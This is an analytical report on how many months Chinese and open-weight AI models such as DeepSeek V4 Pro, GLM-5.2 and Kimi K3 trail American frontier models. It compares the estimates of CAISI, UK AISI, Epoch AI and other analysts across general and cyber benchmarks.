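| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | no | 92% | 92% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
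| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | no | – | 95% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | no | 92% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

In science and mathematics, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 or slightly ahead. It was far behind on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and it also trailed on SWE-bench Verified and in cybersecurity. It beat GPT-5 on all four tests for which both have scores. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough because CAISI may have changed its test settings between December and May, but it suggests that the eight-month lag depends heavily on a few tests that CAISI added in between.

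### The dispute over hidden tests

The argument for PortBench and ARC-AGI-2 is that developers had little chance to train on them. PortBench is not public, and only a limited number of outside parties may have seen the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 questions. CAISI also committed to its benchmarks in advance, whereas a developer can choose which results to publish. One of CAISI's charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trailed, but the eight-month estimate uses the whole set.

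The main objection is that outsiders can't check a hidden test. When CAISI published its estimate, it had described PortBench only briefly and promised the details later, so outsiders couldn't look for faulty tasks, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, or for tasks that suit the way American models tend to work. CAISI is also part of the US Department of Commerce, which has an interest in how American companies compare with Chinese ones.

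Private tests may be less private for American models than for open-weight ones. CAISI runs open-weight models on its own servers but reaches OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, so its hidden questions have passed through outside systems only when it tested the American models. CAISI still regards PortBench as uncontaminated.

Critics can also question the choice of skills. ARC-AGI-2 carried a fifth of the weight by itself because it was the only current test of abstract reasoning. Few customers buy a model to solve abstract puzzles, so a developer whose customers mainly want programming help could reasonably object to this weighting.

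V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, which is private, but by only five on SWE-bench Verified, which is public. It is hard to tell how much secrecy contributed to this difference, because saturation could explain all of it. On a logistic scale, the deficit is 0.65 units on PortBench and 0.28 on SWE-bench Verified. But SWE-bench Verified has so many faulty problems that a model with no inside information could be expected to reach only about 84%. If 84% is the maximum, the five-point deficit becomes 0.76 units, slightly more than on PortBench. This calculation is rough, partly because some newer models have scored above 84%.

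The lag also depends on price. CAISI looked for an American model that did about as well as V4 Pro on public benchmarks without costing significantly more per token, and only GPT-5.4 mini qualified. GPT-5.4 mini scored 749 to V4 Pro's 800, so V4 Pro may not have been behind at all for a customer limited to that price.

### GLM-5.2 and a different set of tests

In July, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. This implies a lag of six months at release. The fit again covered 35 models, but on 15 benchmarks. CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added a second current cyber test, so PortBench was the only remaining private capability test. If each field still had equal weight, the private tests' share of the current tests' weight fell from 30% to 12.5%.

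The lags CAISI reported for GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro may not be comparable. The two models scored within 2.1 percentage points of each other on each of the seven non-cyber tests given to both. Yet CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with an American model from December and V4 Pro with GPT-5, from August. GLM-5.2 is better at cyber tasks, which accounts for some of the difference. Removing ARC-AGI-2 and refitting the scale may account for the rest. If CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5, GLM-5.2's lag would have been ten months.

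Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's programming ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

Poor testing conditions probably don't explain that result. CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and reproduced two of the developer's published scores to rule out serving errors. For the mathematics tests it also used a prompt supplied by Z.ai, without which scores were 5 to 10% lower. Such a difference matters a great deal near the ceiling, where a fall from 98% to 90% on a test of equally hard questions equals almost seven months of progress at the frontier speed used in the earlier examples.

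### Kimi K3 and the single cyber benchmark

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. A week later, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the leading American models in cyber, but above GLM-5.2. The text gives no lag in months, so the figure of about six months that Chris McGuire attributed to the UK and US governments must have been read off the assessment's chart or come from another source.

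K3's overall cyber score rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks, because the model's hosting arrangements limited which tests UK AISI and CAISI could run. The other models' scores come from more tasks and cover more areas of cyber work, so the two institutes give K3 a wider interval. By a rough calculation, 41 pass-or-fail tasks would give a 95% interval of at least 0.6 units either way, or about two months at the speed of the American frontier on CAISI's general scale. The benchmark gives partial credit, which should narrow the interval somewhat, but the score still doesn't measure K3's ability in areas the benchmark leaves out.

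K3's position above GLM-5.2 also puts an upper limit on its lag. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 in cyber, and Opus 4.6 was about five months old when K3 came out. If K3 is the better of the two open models, its cyber lag on the same measure should be about five months at most. McGuire's estimate of six months is slightly longer, but well within the likely error.

### The other cyber estimates

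AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on longer exercises in simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro matched one released five months earlier. In the longer exercise for which AISI published results, GLM-5.2 matched a model almost seven months older.

V4 Pro did worse in that exercise than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the cyber frontier even when it came out. So V4 Pro's lag there must be more than seven months, above the headline range of four to seven. AISI treats the longer exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stopped because it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

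All the models took the same tests, so these lags contain no link error. The matches on the short tasks also held when AISI used its full set of 96 tasks and a much larger computing budget. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

Both institutes measured what the models can do, which may differ from what the public can get them to do. CAISI tested the newest American models with their system-level safeguards turned off, but the versions sold to the public have those safeguards, so ordinary users may be unable to get the performance that CAISI measured.

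Barry's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 is longer than CAISI's estimate of four months for GLM-5.2, although GLM-5.3 is the newer model. The two estimates use different tests and scales, so they don't show that open models lost ground. Timing may also contribute to the difference. If the lag is counted back from the study's publication in mid-October, it starts between mid-March and mid-April, around the time when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made their unusually large advances. Until an open model matched those advances, its lag would grow by a day every day.

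Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). His estimate overlaps with the top of AISI's range, but it was a judgement not based on any published test.

### Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States

Epoch AI's seven-month average covers 2023 to 2025. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese model so far and finds the last date on which the best American model was no more than one ECI point ahead of it. The shortest lag was four months, and the longest was 14 months, in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

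The one-point allowance can greatly affect the measured lag. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max came out on 24 September 2025 and scored 145.3, about 1.5 points below OpenAI's o3, which was released on 16 April. Epoch AI's rule therefore gives it a lag of a little over five months. With an allowance of 1.5 points, it would count as level with o3, and its lag would be two and a half months, measured from the release of xAI's Grok 4 in July. The uncertainty interval for Qwen3-Max's score, 139.8 to 153.2, was far wider than either allowance.

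Epoch AI says that the gap between American and Chinese models is much like the gap between closed and open models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open. Yet in October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at only three months on the same index. American open models such as Meta's Llama may explain some of the difference, but how the two studies define the lag probably explains more. The significance test in the study of open models is usually looser than an allowance of one ECI point. The US–China study also averaged over days instead of ECI points, so the long wait for a Chinese model to match GPT-4 had more weight in its average.

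### Gaps of 2.7% and 3%

Other reports state the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. According to Mozilla's first *State of Open Source AI* report, the performance gap between open models and leading closed ones has narrowed to 3%. *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* (Shrivastava, 2026) describes this figure as an average across leading benchmarks. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index gives a leaderboard difference of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models.

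A gap of 3% is compatible with a lag of eight months, because the average gap across benchmarks will be small if most of them are nearly saturated. In CAISI's evaluation, V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by an average of 3.4 points on the five science and mathematics tests and 25 points on the two software tests and ARC-AGI-2.

Percentages of a leaderboard rating are even harder to interpret. Many leaderboards use chess-style ratings, on which the best models might score around 1,500. A 2.7% difference would be about 40 points, and the leading model would win about 56% of direct comparisons. If the publisher added 1,000 points to every rating, the same difference would shrink to 1.6%, although the models' chances of winning would not change. To get a lag from the rating, an analyst would need the date when an American model first reached the best Chinese model's level.

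### The same two models on every measure

Following V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 from one measure to another removes differences between models as an explanation:

| Measure | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks | about 2 months | – |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, from AISI | 5 months | 4 months |
| Cyber scale, from CAISI | – | 4 months |
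| Long cyber exercise, from AISI | more than 7 months | almost 7 months |
| General scale, from CAISI (V4 Pro) and CAISI (GLM-5.2) | 8 months | 6 months |

The reported lag differs by two or three months depending on the kind of skill tested. AISI defined lag the same way for its short and long cyber tests, but the lag on the long exercise was almost three months longer for GLM-5.2 and more than two months longer for V4 Pro.

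The choice of evaluator seems to matter less when the skills tested are similar, though the evidence is one result for one model. CAISI and AISI both matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, CAISI on its cyber scale and AISI on its short tasks. CAISI used public cyber tests and AISI used its own, so their agreement gives no sign that public cyber tests inflated GLM-5.2's results.

The largest disagreement, between the Artificial Analysis index and CAISI's general scale, is almost six months for V4 Pro but less than three for GLM-5.2. CAISI gave private tests more weight in the V4 Pro evaluation than in the GLM-5.2 one, so we would expect this pattern if private tests lengthen the measured lag. But the extra weight came from ARC-AGI-2, which also tests a different skill. An evaluator would have to compare public and private puzzles of the same kind and difficulty to separate the two effects.

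Different definitions of the lag could account for another month or two. yaroslavvb looks for the first closed model that scored at least as high, while CAISI looks for the American model with the most similar score, which may be older and slightly weaker. Choosing between these definitions changed Kimi K2.6's lag by more than a month. That is too small to explain why V4 Pro is two months behind on one scale and eight on another, so most of that difference must come from the tests and how the scales combine them.

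### Is the lag growing or shrinking?

The studies that compare two periods don't agree:

| Study | Earlier lag | Later lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber | 6 to 10 months, open models from January to September 2025 | 4 to 7 months, models from April and June 2026 |
| yaroslavvb, general | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, June 2026 |
| Epoch AI, general | 3 months, in the October 2025 study | 4 months, January to May 2026, in the May 2026 study |
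| CAISI, general | 8 months, April 2026, for V4 Pro | 6 months, June 2026, for GLM-5.2 |

The best evidence of a recent change in the lag comes from AISI, which kept a fixed set of 70 short tasks to compare models over time. These tasks serve as anchor items. But AISI hasn't published the individual results behind its 2025 range, and its 2026 range comes from only two models. The two ranges also overlap from six to seven months.

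yaroslavvb's chart shows a much steeper fall, from almost ten months to between two and 3.5. A forum post, *how far do open weights trail the frontier*, replaced the Artificial Analysis scores with the ECI and got a noticeably different curve. Its author found the original chart's collapse at the end odd and suggested that the lack of a logistic curve might be to blame. Stretching the final index couldn't cause this, because it leaves first-crossing lags unchanged. The two indices must therefore put some models in a different order, which can happen when one averages raw percentages and the other adjusts each benchmark for difficulty.

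Epoch AI's estimate of the lag rose from three months to four, which is within the margin of error. CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six in less than two months, and the fall coincided with a change of tests. Neither change provides more than a little evidence about whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

The evidence for a shrinking lag is clearer over a longer period. In May 2024, Epoch AI measured 14 months between GPT-4 and the first Chinese model to pass it. In 2026, no published test put V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 close to 14 months behind, although the long cyber exercise gave no upper limit for V4 Pro's lag. It is unclear whether the lag has changed since mid-2025. To find out, an evaluator would have to run the leading open and closed models from both years on the same unsaturated tests, using one definition of lag.
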